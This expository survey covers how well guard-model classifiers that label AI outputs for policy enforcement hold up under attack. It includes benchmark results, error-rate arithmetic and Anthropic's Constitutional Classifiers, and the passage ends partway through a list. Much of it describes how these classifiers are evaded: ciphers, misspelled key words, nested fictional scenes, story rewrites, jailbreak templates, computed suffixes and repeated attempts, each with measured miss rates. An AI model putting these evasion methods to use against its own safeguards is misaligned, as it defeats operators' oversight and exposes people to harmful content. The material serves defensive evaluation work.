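# Adversarial robustness of classifiers that label AI outputs for policy enforcement

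## How a label becomes an enforcement decision, and how it can fail

Companies that run generative AI systems cannot have people read everything those systems produce, so a second model assigns the output labels such as "gives exploit code", "sexual" or "toxic". Based on these labels and the company's policy, the system lets the output through, blocks it, sends the request to a different model, queues the output for a human reviewer, or suspends the user's account. The second model is called a labelling classifier, and the property each label describes is called an attribute. Many labelling classifiers today are guard models, which are language models, or models that process both text and images, trained specifically for this job. A labelling classifier's adversarial robustness is the degree to which its labels stay correct when someone is trying to make them wrong.

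Labeling errors can let harmful outputs through, which is the failure most research addresses. They can also lead to harmless outputs being blocked or to penalties for the people who requested them. Both kinds of error can happen by accident, or someone can cause them deliberately.

Attacks on classifiers are older than chatbots. In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could alter messages to get past simple linear filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a general way to compute input changes that fool neural networks, often ones too small for a person to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces this history in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and says that researchers have repeatedly published defences that hold against weak attacks but fail against stronger ones.

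### From output to action

When a user sends a prompt and a model writes a reply x, the classifier computes a score f(x) between 0 and 1 for each attribute. The label is positive if f(x) > t, where t is a threshold the operator has chosen. A policy rule then turns one or more labels into an action.

According to OpenAI's developer guide, its free moderation service for developers returns a score and a yes-or-no label for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. The developer decides what to do next, such as filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer or intervening with the account. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

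The guide also lists several ways this process can fail without an attacker. A model's refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful thing the model declines to help with. Some categories cover only text, and the service returns a score of 0 in those categories for an image sent without text, so a rule that treats 0 as "clean" will pass images that no classifier has checked for those categories. OpenAI keeps upgrading the underlying model, so a threshold tuned on older scores may need retuning. The moderation step also sometimes fails and returns an error instead of a score.

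The policy rule needs a default for when the classifier returns no usable label. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops programmers from sending confidential data to AI coding tools, sorts prompts into allow, review and block. It blocks whenever the classifier times out, returns something unreadable or cannot be reached, because a miss exposes data irreversibly while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

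In principle the same comparison fixes the threshold. Suppose the score were a true probability p that the output is harmful, that a miss costs M, and that a false alarm costs A. Letting the output through costs p × M on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × A, so flagging is cheaper whenever

p > A / (A + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is 0.01, provided the classifier's scores are true probabilities. They seldom are, and nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much worse a miss is when the output helps with, say, a biological weapon. So developers often choose a threshold that keeps refusals at a rate they can tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set the thresholds of classifiers at the AI company Anthropic so that they would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. An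 operator can also set the threshold lower than the policy needs, as a safety margin, and accept more false alarms.

### Two kinds of error, and why rarity matters

A missed output has the attribute and gets no flag. A false alarm is a flag on an output that lacks the attribute. Three rates describe how often each happens:

- Recall, r, is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags. The miss rate is 1 − r.
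- The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful.

Papers often report the complements of r and a. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), for instance, uses the missed-attack rate, 1 − r, and the benign pass rate, 1 − a.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measures this trade-off for a filter called Jev at different thresholds. At lower thresholds, the protected model answered fewer harmful prompts but refused more legitimate ones. The best threshold also depended on what the experimenters measured. It was 0.60 for sorting prompts into harmful and harmless, and 0.74 for the whole system's final behavior, which included the model's own refusals.

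Recall and the false-alarm rate each look at one kind of output at a time. Precision mixes the two kinds, so it also depends on how common harmful outputs are. Call that share the base rate, π. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a).

A large service might handle 100 million exchanges, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. If its classifier has 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and misses 50. It also flags about 50,000 of the roughly 99,999,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of the roughly 51,000 flags are correct, so precision is about 2%.

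A false-alarm rate of 0.05% is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% on Anthropic's production traffic, and since nearly all of that traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate is close to the flag rate. The previous generation of the system refused 0.38% of traffic. At that rate, the same 100 million exchanges would produce 380,000 false alarms, and precision would fall to about 0.25%.

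The classifier's precision depends heavily on the assumed rate of 1 in 100,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates higher rates for two other rare attributes, with possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05%. At those rates, a classifier with the recall and false-alarm rate above would have a precision of about 16% and 49%, respectively. OpenAI compares the problem to medical screening, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

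Whether 2% precision is tolerable depends on what a flag triggers. If it only blocks a reply, 50,000 of 100 million exchanges end in an unhelpful refusal, which many operators would accept to block the 950 real cases. If it sends the exchange to a reviewer, the reviewer reads about 54 exchanges to find one real case. If it bans the account, the operator wrongly bans about 53 people for each correct ban. No single threshold suits all three actions, so a sensible operator requires far more evidence for a ban than for a refusal.

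Requiring repeated flags before a ban does less to prevent wrongful bans if false alarms fall on the same few people, which is likely. Toxicologists and penetration testers, for example, write about alarming subjects every day. Even if false alarms were random, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would give a user with 1,000 harmless exchanges a 39% chance of at least one flag.

Public figures on sanctions give little indication of how often this happens. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. For July to December 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. Neither percentage is a classifier's error rate, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaches of its terms and for sign-ups from unsupported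 countries, and the overturned bans exclude wrongly banned users who never appeal.

Test scores are a poor guide to precision in use. Jev had an average precision of 0.997 on 970 test prompts, where 1 is perfect. But the test set drew on two collections of harmful prompts, and even one harmful prompt in 970 would be a hundred times the base rate in the worked example. Overall accuracy is also misleading. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared classifiers that reason in writing before answering with the same classifiers answering immediately. Reasoning raised overall accuracy but lowered recall at the very low false-alarm rates needed in deployment, which are often below 1%.

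All of these rates also assume that someone knows the right label. OpenAI found that the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Automatic judges can disagree much more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, on three small open models. One jailbreak translated the harmful request into a little-used language. A keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave this jailbreak a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model with written grading criteria gave it 2.7%. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 replies reviewed only translated the request back into English.

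### Rules that combine several labels

Few policies forbid an attribute outright. A platform may want to block sexual content but keep sex education, so its rule reads "block if sexual and not educational". That rule needs two labels, and a single mistake on either can reverse the decision:

| What the output is | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, not educational | Miss on "sexual" | Wrongly allowed |
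| Sexual, not educational | False alarm on "educational" | Wrongly allowed |
| Sexual and educational | Miss on "educational" | Wrongly blocked |
| Neither | False alarm on "sexual" | Wrongly blocked |

Someone can therefore get forbidden content past the policy either by hiding the sexual element or by making the output look like a lesson. False positives are usually just a nuisance, but when a rule contains an exception, wrongly detecting that exception can let forbidden content through.

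If every label is right, the decision is right, so the probability of a wrong decision is at most the sum of the labels' error rates. With a 3% error rate on "sexual" and 4% on "educational", the rule errs on at most 7% of outputs, even if the two classifiers tend to fail together. The actual rate is usually lower because many labeling errors don't change the decision. For example, a wrong "educational" label on a soup recipe has no effect. But the limit applies only to the kind of outputs on which the operator measured the error rates, and an attacker will choose outputs on which the weakest label fails.

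Labels from one supplier can differ a lot in reliability. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. It ranges from 0.950 for "sexual" to 0.637 for threatening harassment. The measure depends partly on how common each category was in the test data, so the gap does not reflect quality alone, but a developer who combines these labels in one rule should not assume that they are equally reliable. OpenAI's "sexual" category also excludes sex education and wellness by definition, which puts the exception inside a single classifier. That classifier can still misjudge either the sexual content or the exception, but the developer can no longer tell which error occurred.

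### Who attacks, and what they can see

An evasion attack is a deliberate change that makes a classifier miss content it should flag, while a false-trigger attack is one that makes it flag harmless content. NIST calls both "evasion" because both change the label. The person behind an evasion attack is usually the user, who wants the forbidden output. A false-trigger attack usually comes from someone who wants to harm another person by getting that person's requests refused or account suspended, which is a form of denial of service.

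*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) is an early demonstration of the second kind. The attacker in this scenario can tamper with the template that a victim's software wraps around every request, for instance through a compromised settings file. An insert of about 30 characters, with no obviously harmful meaning, made Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 flag over 97% of harmless requests. The insert worked across many different requests, so the attacker didn't need to know what the victim would ask, but did need the guard model's weights. The test covered requests rather than outputs.

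An attacker with access to the weights is in the strongest position, because they can calculate which changes move the score fastest. This access is the realistic assumption for an open guard model that anyone can download. An attacker who sees only scores can try changes and keep the ones that help. An attacker who learns only whether the system blocked a request gets a single bit per try and has to search for the boundary between blocked and allowed. That is slower, but NIST reports that recent methods of attack without inside knowledge typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also develop the attack on a substitute model, because changes that fool one classifier often fool another. Hiding the scores makes attacks harder, and so does counting flags per account, since every failed probe leaves evidence, but neither rules them out.

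Whether the attacker reacts to the defence matters as much, so a robustness figure is of little use without the kind of attacker it was measured against. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI systems that browse the web, the non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and uses one fixed page per attack. The adaptive attacker may query the defended system for up to 10 rounds and revise the attack after each reply. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that had held fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%. Its adaptive attack succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

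### Why repeated attempts matter

Most enforcement systems let a user try again. If the classifier misses a harmful output with probability m on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one miss in K tries is

1 − (1 − m)^K.

For m = 1% and K = 100 this comes to 63%. Repeated attempts can succeed even if the classifier always returns the same score for the same text, because the generating model writes a somewhat different reply on each run, and each reply is another chance for the classifier to err.

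Even an unaltered harmful request can succeed if it is repeated. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 such requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. Their language-model judge classified none as answered after one try and half as answered after 100 tries. The true figure may be lower, because some of the replies were incoherent and picking the best of 100 replies gives the judge 100 chances to be wrong.

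Repeated attempts are not independent, and measured success rates can differ widely from the formula's predictions. Two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, show this. They measured whole AI systems rather than classifiers alone, but the same arithmetic applies. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026) reports success rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% in one attempt and 20.0% within 15, where the formula predicts 38%.

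The shortfall arises because some requests are more likely to get through than others. A 1% average miss rate could mean that every harmful request gets through 1% of the time, or that one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do. In the second case, trying each request 100 times succeeds no more often than trying it once. Real requests fall between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attempts at mathematics problems and at jailbreaks. For any single problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all of them, it usually fell far more slowly, as a power law, because a long tail almost never succeeded.

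*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this in its forecasts by letting the success rate vary from request to request according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The choice of curve strongly affects the forecast. For example, if the curve has a mean of 1% and most of its weight close to zero (parameters 0.1 and 9.9), the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 22%, compared with 63% if every request had a 1% success rate.

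Variation between requests always pulls the average below the formula. Adaptive attackers have the opposite effect, because they learn from each failure and their later attempts are better. A determined attacker's success rate can therefore be higher or lower than the formula's result. To find the risk from 100 attempts, an operator has to measure 100 attempts by attackers who learn as they go.

### What is special about generated content

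The classic attack on an image classifier starts from an existing picture and changes it slightly. With generated content, the attacker usually writes only a prompt, and the model writes the output that the classifier reads. The prompt therefore has to make the model both produce forbidden content and put it in a form that the classifier misses.

An attacker can have the model disguise its own output, since the model can follow instructions about form as well as content. Cunningham and colleagues found that some outputs look harmless in isolation, and their meaning becomes clear only when they are read with the prompt. A classifier that reads only the output cannot catch these, so many labelling classifiers read both.

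An attacker can change an output by any amount, as long as it still serves the attacker's purpose. This makes the set of possible evasions hard to describe, and so hard to cover with a certificate, which is a proof that a label is stable or correct for every input in a stated set.

The attacker still needs a useful answer, and disguising an answer can make it wrong or garbled. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss of quality by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbreaking the models. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. On those figures, some attacks that get through may give the attacker little of use.

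Jailbreaks can degrade a model's answers, but the strongest models lose much less performance than weaker ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, given the most time to think, lost 7.7%. Much of the gap came from ciphers, which the stronger models could decode and the weaker ones could not. The strongest automated attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%, and versions that evaded the classifier better did not reduce it more than the others. Performance fell more on questions that require long reasoning than on recall questions, and in a preliminary test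 on a longer agentic task, the average loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless advise developers not to count on such losses when arguing that a system is safe.

### Attributes that the output does not show

A reader can check some attributes by looking at the output, such as whether a passage contains working exploit code or an image shows nudity, borderline cases aside. Policies also depend on facts outside the output, such as consent and authorisation. An intimate image made with the subject's consent can be identical to one made without it, and a tester hired by a system's owner can use the same exploit code as a criminal. None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation service covers consent or authorisation.

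For such attributes, training cannot reduce the error rate below a certain minimum. Suppose 70% of the people who receive a certain kind of exploit code have permission to use it, and their outputs look just like everyone else's. A classifier that reads only the output cannot distinguish the two groups. Flagging every output would be wrong 70% of the time. Passing every output would be wrong 30% of the time, and no other rule based on the output alone does better. A robustness certificate would not help, because a stable label can still be wrong.

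Giving the classifier the prompt as well as the output helps less when the decision depends on the user's permission than when content is disguised, because users can claim permission they don't have. Evidence of permission has to come from a source the attacker does not control, such as a verified identity, a contract with the system's owner or a record of consent, and the policy rule has to be able to use it.

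Other attributes are visible only across several outputs. OpenAI describes ChatGPT conversations where the signs of self-harm, or of a plan to hurt others, are subtle and spread over many messages, each ordinary when read alone. A classifier that scores one exchange at a time can miss what the conversation is about even if it labels every exchange correctly.

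## Open guard models tested on altered and unfamiliar inputs

Anyone can download and attack an open guard model, so much of the independent evidence on labelling classifiers concerns these models. The two broadest studies covered here tested them only on prompts. There is less evidence on outputs, which matter more for a policy about generated content.

### How a guard model produces a label

The input to a guard model contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to classify either the user's last message or the reply to it. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories the text falls under. Meta introduced this design in *Llama Guard* (2023), using the general-purpose model Llama 2-7B as the base.

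The same answer also provides a score. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The score compares two of these:

f(x) = P("unsafe") / (P("safe") + P("unsafe")).

A model that assigns a probability of 0.3 to "unsafe" and 0.7 to "safe" will usually output "safe", but an operator with a threshold of 0.2 would still flag the text. A test that uses only the most likely answer effectively sets the threshold at 0.5.

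The current version of Llama Guard has 14 categories, which Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* defines by what a response does, such as enabling or encouraging violent crime. None covers a prompt that only tries to disable a model's safeguards, but Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category for such prompts. Two guard models can therefore disagree about a prompt even when each applies its own policy correctly.

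Since the categories are part of the input, an operator can in principle rewrite them to fit a different policy, but in practice this has little effect on the models' verdicts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose and specialised models as safety judges. The judges could learn from new information in the prompt, but they seldom changed a verdict when the new definition of safety differed from the one they had learned in training.

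Some newer guard models classify text without writing an answer. LeanGuard, the model in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), reads the whole text at once and returns a score in a single step.

### The main families

The table lists five widely used families of text guard models. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B), and the last two columns give average F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100.

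| Family | Developer | Current version | F1 on prompts | F1 on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama Guard 4, 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2B, 9B and 27B (scores for 27B) | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | Granite Guardian 4.1, 8B | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6B, 4B and 8B (scores for 8B) | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 |

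The scores come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) by Alibaba's Qwen Team, which did not test Granite Guardian. IBM released Granite Guardian 4.1 in April 2026 as a direct replacement for version 3.3.

Qwen3Guard labels texts "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The Qwen Team trained some models to lean towards "safe" and others towards "unsafe", and labelled a text controversial when the two kinds disagreed. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The published averages, 90.0 on prompts and 83.9 on outputs, use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. An operator has to pick one mode for all traffic, so the table gives averages for strict mode. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard is about level with WildGuard on prompts and ahead of it on outputs.

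Scores on ordinary benchmarks have barely improved since 2024. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduced LLaDA-Guard, which scored 84.91 on benchmarks kept out of its training, while WildGuard, from 2024, scored 84.83. LLaDA-Guard had a clearer advantage on harmless prompts that look harmful, wrongly flagging fewer of them than WildGuard or Qwen3Guard did. Llama Guard 3 and 4 labelled 94.8% and 93.2% of such prompts correctly, but they lagged on the other benchmarks.

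Every model scored in the table does worse on outputs than on prompts, though the two averages cover partly different benchmarks. *ExpGuard* (2026) allows a closer comparison because three of its benchmarks contain both prompts and outputs. On those three, the original Llama Guard missed about 49% of harmful prompts and 60% of harmful outputs. A variant that Nvidia had tuned to flag more missed about 23% of harmful prompts but 16% of harmful outputs. An operator therefore can't estimate a guard model's reliability on outputs from its results on prompts.

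### Altered prompts

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured how small and large changes to a prompt affect its label. They tested 13 guard models and a general-purpose Mistral model with two different instructions. The guard models included Llama Guard 1 to 3, ShieldGemma, and Granite Guardian 3 and 3.1. As of February 2025, Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for 56% of guard-model downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for open models.

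The test set had 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, all in English. It contained no AI outputs. Four of the alterations change only how the request is worded or written. The other four come from jailbreak research and embed the request in other material or add text to it. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that the models missed.

| Alteration | Average of 15 models | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B |
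|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Typing errors in key words | 31% | 20% | 5% |
| Disguised spelling of key words | 42% | 32% | 4% |
| Ciphers | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Euphemisms and hints | 30% | 32% | 6% |
| Jailbreak templates from online forums | 61% | 100% | 1% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 39% | 15% | 2% |
| Request encoded in a programming task | 92% | 87% | 100% |
| Computed suffix of four tokens | 96% | 100% | 98% |

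Most of these figures are for an attacker who tries every variant of an alteration and keeps whichever works for each prompt. For every unsafe prompt, for example, at least one of the 84 jailbreak templates got past Llama Guard 3 8B, but a template picked at random did so only 10% of the time. The euphemisms needed no such search, since Bassani and Sanchez wrote one version of each prompt by hand. Computing the suffix requires access to the guard model's weights. Even a one-token suffix evaded the models 44.5% of the time on average.

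A prompt that the guard model misses does harm only if the protected model understands and answers it. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models decode ciphers better, and the guard models in this test had at most about 9 billion parameters. If an operator puts a small guard model in front of a much more capable model, an attacker can use encodings that only the more capable model can decode.

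Granite Guardian held up best against typing errors, disguised spelling and euphemisms, partly because it was more likely to flag any prompt with odd spelling. Version 3.1 8B flagged 1% of the safe prompts as originally written, but 10% to 27% of them with typing errors, depending on the kind of error. When Bassani and Sanchez replaced letters with similar-looking characters, it flagged 92%. The smallest model in the family, version 3 2B, flagged at least 40% of safe prompts for every kind of typing error. Such a filter could wrongly block many prompts from users who type badly or write in a second language. An attacker could also trigger false flags without any calculation, just by altering the spelling.

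The same problem was most extreme with ciphers. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flagged every prompt, safe or unsafe, in one cipher and none in another, so its labels carried no information about what the prompts asked for. Without the safe prompts as a control, the first result would have looked like perfect robustness. Similarly, MD-Judge, an academic guard model, flagged every unsafe request inside jailbreak templates, but also 89% of the safe ones.

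IBM reported that its Granite Guardian models topped a new benchmark of guard models, which Bassani and Sanchez had created in earlier work. A guard model can evidently rank high on a leaderboard and still often flag harmless questions that contain misspellings.

Only the developers of Granite Guardian and MD-Judge reported training their models on attacks of this kind. Bassani and Sanchez suspected that some models recognised one published attack, the nested fictional scenes, by its wording, so they reworded it, kept its logic and ran it again. The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of unsafe prompts in the original version and between 29% and 98% in the new one. ShieldGemma 9B's miss rate rose from 33% to 80%. Familiarity with the wording probably explains much of this, but not all, because Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate also rose, from 15% to 68%, and its developers reported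 no such training. The new version may also have been harder to detect.

Bassani and Sanchez warn against reading the good results as proof of general robustness. The test uses 100 blatant prompts, so it can expose a weakness but can't show that a model would catch subtler requests.

### New prompts, and the question of contamination

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. This study, too, covered only prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy (85.3%), followed by WildGuard (82.8%) and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (81.0%).

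Young compared the models' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard's fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Young suggests that the cause may be contamination, meaning that test items or close copies of them were in the training data, so the scores would partly measure memory. Young concedes that the study can't prove this, and the two sets of prompts differ in at least two other ways that would produce a gap.

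The first is their composition. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless conversation, whereas all but 10 of the new prompts are supposed to be refused. A model that lets almost everything through gets several hundred correct answers on the public set and hardly any on the new one. Young's published totals allow an estimate for harmful prompts alone. By that estimate, Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so its reported gap of 26 percentage points almost disappears. The correction changes little for Qwen3Guard, which caught roughly 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the new ones.

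The second difference is what counts as harmful. Young's new prompts mostly place a request in a professional setting, such as research or a corporate security review, and some look innocent. One asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. In another, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database, which is a problem only if the claim is false. The annotators agreed closely about the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they may all have applied a stricter standard than the one Alibaba or Meta trained for.

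Such differences in standard can shift scores substantially. On Aegis, a benchmark with strict labels, Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation benchmark, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Within each benchmark, the model and prompts stayed the same and only the treatment of controversial cases changed. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found more of this conflict between benchmarks for prompts than between benchmarks for outputs. The Qwen Team guesses that some benchmark makers would allow a borderline prompt and trust the model to answer it safely, while others would block it.

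Labelling probably distorts the public half of Young's test as well. About 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts were jailbreaks, and the test counted only a refusal as correct for all of them. Llama Guard, unlike Qwen3Guard, has no category for jailbreak attempts, which may largely explain why Llama Guard 3 8B scored only 22%. When Bassani and Sanchez put genuinely unsafe requests into jailbreak templates, the same model caught 90% of them on average.

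None of this rules out contamination, which does happen to guard models. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) includes an audit by the model's own developers, who compared 736,803 training texts with the benchmarks they had used for testing. Although they had tried to filter out overlaps beforehand, 21.3% of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis 2.0, a common benchmark, overlapped with the training data, including 176 that appeared word for word. The overlap was 27.1% for a Russian prompt-injection benchmark and 0.42% for OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The scan could not detect translated or disguised copies, so the true overlap may be higher.

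The audit covers a different model, and Young's study includes no such audit of Qwen3Guard. Harder prompts and a different standard plausibly explain much of Qwen3Guard's drop, and memorization of public jailbreaks may explain some of the rest, but Young's data can't separate these effects. A better experiment would be to rewrite public prompts without changing what they ask for, as Bassani and Sanchez did with one attack, and have people who know each model's policy check the labels.

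Whatever the cause, an operator choosing a guard model by its scores on public prompts would have favoured Qwen3Guard, which did worse on the new prompts than WildGuard, two versions of Granite Guardian and even the small Llama Guard 3 1B. The margin of error on the 145 new prompts is about 8 points, so the order among the models is uncertain, but Qwen3Guard no longer had the large lead it held on the public prompts.

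Young also found that two models sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%, and some of the answers contained the harmful content the models should have flagged. Granite Guardian labeled 12.5% of harmful prompts safe and correctly flagged only 49.9%, so the remaining 38% or so presumably got no readable label. It would therefore miss about one harmful prompt in eight if the system blocks whenever the label is unreadable, and about half if the system lets those prompts through.

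### Tests on outputs

The studies by Bassani and Sanchez and by Young used more than 1,600 prompts in total and no outputs. Some of their results should carry over to output classifiers. If a user gets a model to reply in a cipher, a guard model that can't read ciphered prompts is unlikely to be able to read the reply. Other results, such as those on computed suffixes, may not carry over, because the attacker has to make the generating model write the exact suffix in its reply, which is harder than typing it into a prompt.

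*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 8B, ShieldGemma 9B, WildGuard and a classifier built for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. It altered outputs directly, but used only 100 of them, half harmful and half harmless. Another language model rewrote each output as a bulleted list, news report or story, keeping the meaning. A human annotator relabelled the rewritten outputs and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time.

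The story style hurt performance the most, raising the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3's miss rate fell from 4% to 2%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Bulleted lists made little difference to any of the four. The sample was small, so each harmful output counts for two percentage points and WildGuard's increase amounts to five outputs. Still, nobody designed the story style to fool a classifier, and people often ask chatbots for stories.

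Under deliberate attack, text added around the harmful content raised every classifier's miss rate, in WildGuard's case to 100%.

A larger study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), collected human labels for 6,642 replies that four open models gave to harmful requests, some plain and some carrying one of four kinds of attack. The attacks changed only the prompts, and the replies were left as the models wrote them. Llama Guard 3 and three other classifiers then labelled the same replies. On a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, their average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this, at least for JailJudge. The study tested that classifier at every possible threshold on replies from a Llama model, and its score for ranking harmful replies above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where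 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

That result is weak evidence of how accurate Llama Guard 3 would be on all of a service's traffic, because people labelled only the replies that another classifier had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the plain refusals, which any classifier should get right. The study comes much closer to measuring how well a second guard model can check the flags of a first, and on these replies the second model helped very little. Combining several classifiers didn't help either, since they tended to make the same mistakes, and on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong label.

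Neither study of outputs included Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or any version of Granite Guardian.

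## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Of the open guard models that Bassani and Sanchez tested, developers reported training only two families on attacks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its own Claude models, are the best-documented attempt to go further. Anthropic trained them on text altered by attacks, paid people to try to break them, and redesigned them when attacks succeeded. The published tests cover only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

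The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, single methods that work for most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an untrained person who wants to build such a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to many questions and can't tell wrong answers from right ones. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is therefore of limited use to them.

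### Adversarial training

Ordinary training chooses a classifier's parameters θ to make its average loss small. The loss L measures how far the classifier's answer for a text x is from the correct label y. Adversarial training instead makes the loss small on the worst version of each text:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here E is the average over training examples, and S(x) is the set of altered versions of x whose correct label is still y. The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the most damaging alteration, and the outer minimum represents the developer adjusting the classifier to cope with it. Training alternates between the two.

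For images, S(x) is usually the set of pictures that differ from x by at most a small amount per pixel, and an algorithm can search it by following the classifier's gradient. For text about weapons, S(x) contains every translation, paraphrase, code and story that still conveys the harmful information, and nobody can search that set or even write it down.

A developer can, however, produce n altered versions of each text, T₁(x) to Tₙ(x), and train on those. The average loss on the sample is never larger than the worst loss in the whole set:

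(1/n) × Σ L(f_θ(Tⱼ(x)), y) ≤ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y)

The inequality doesn't limit how high the loss can be on alterations that the sample left out, even if the loss on the sample is low. This kind of training can therefore improve robustness but can't guarantee it.

### From a written list to a classifier

Constitutional Classifiers get their name from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the content that the classifiers should allow and the content they should block. Explaining high-school chemistry is on the allowed side, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden side. Sharma and colleagues turned the list into training data in four steps:

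1. A language model without refusal training wrote prompts covering every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
2. Software altered these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions, putting them into known jailbreaks, and combining several of these changes.
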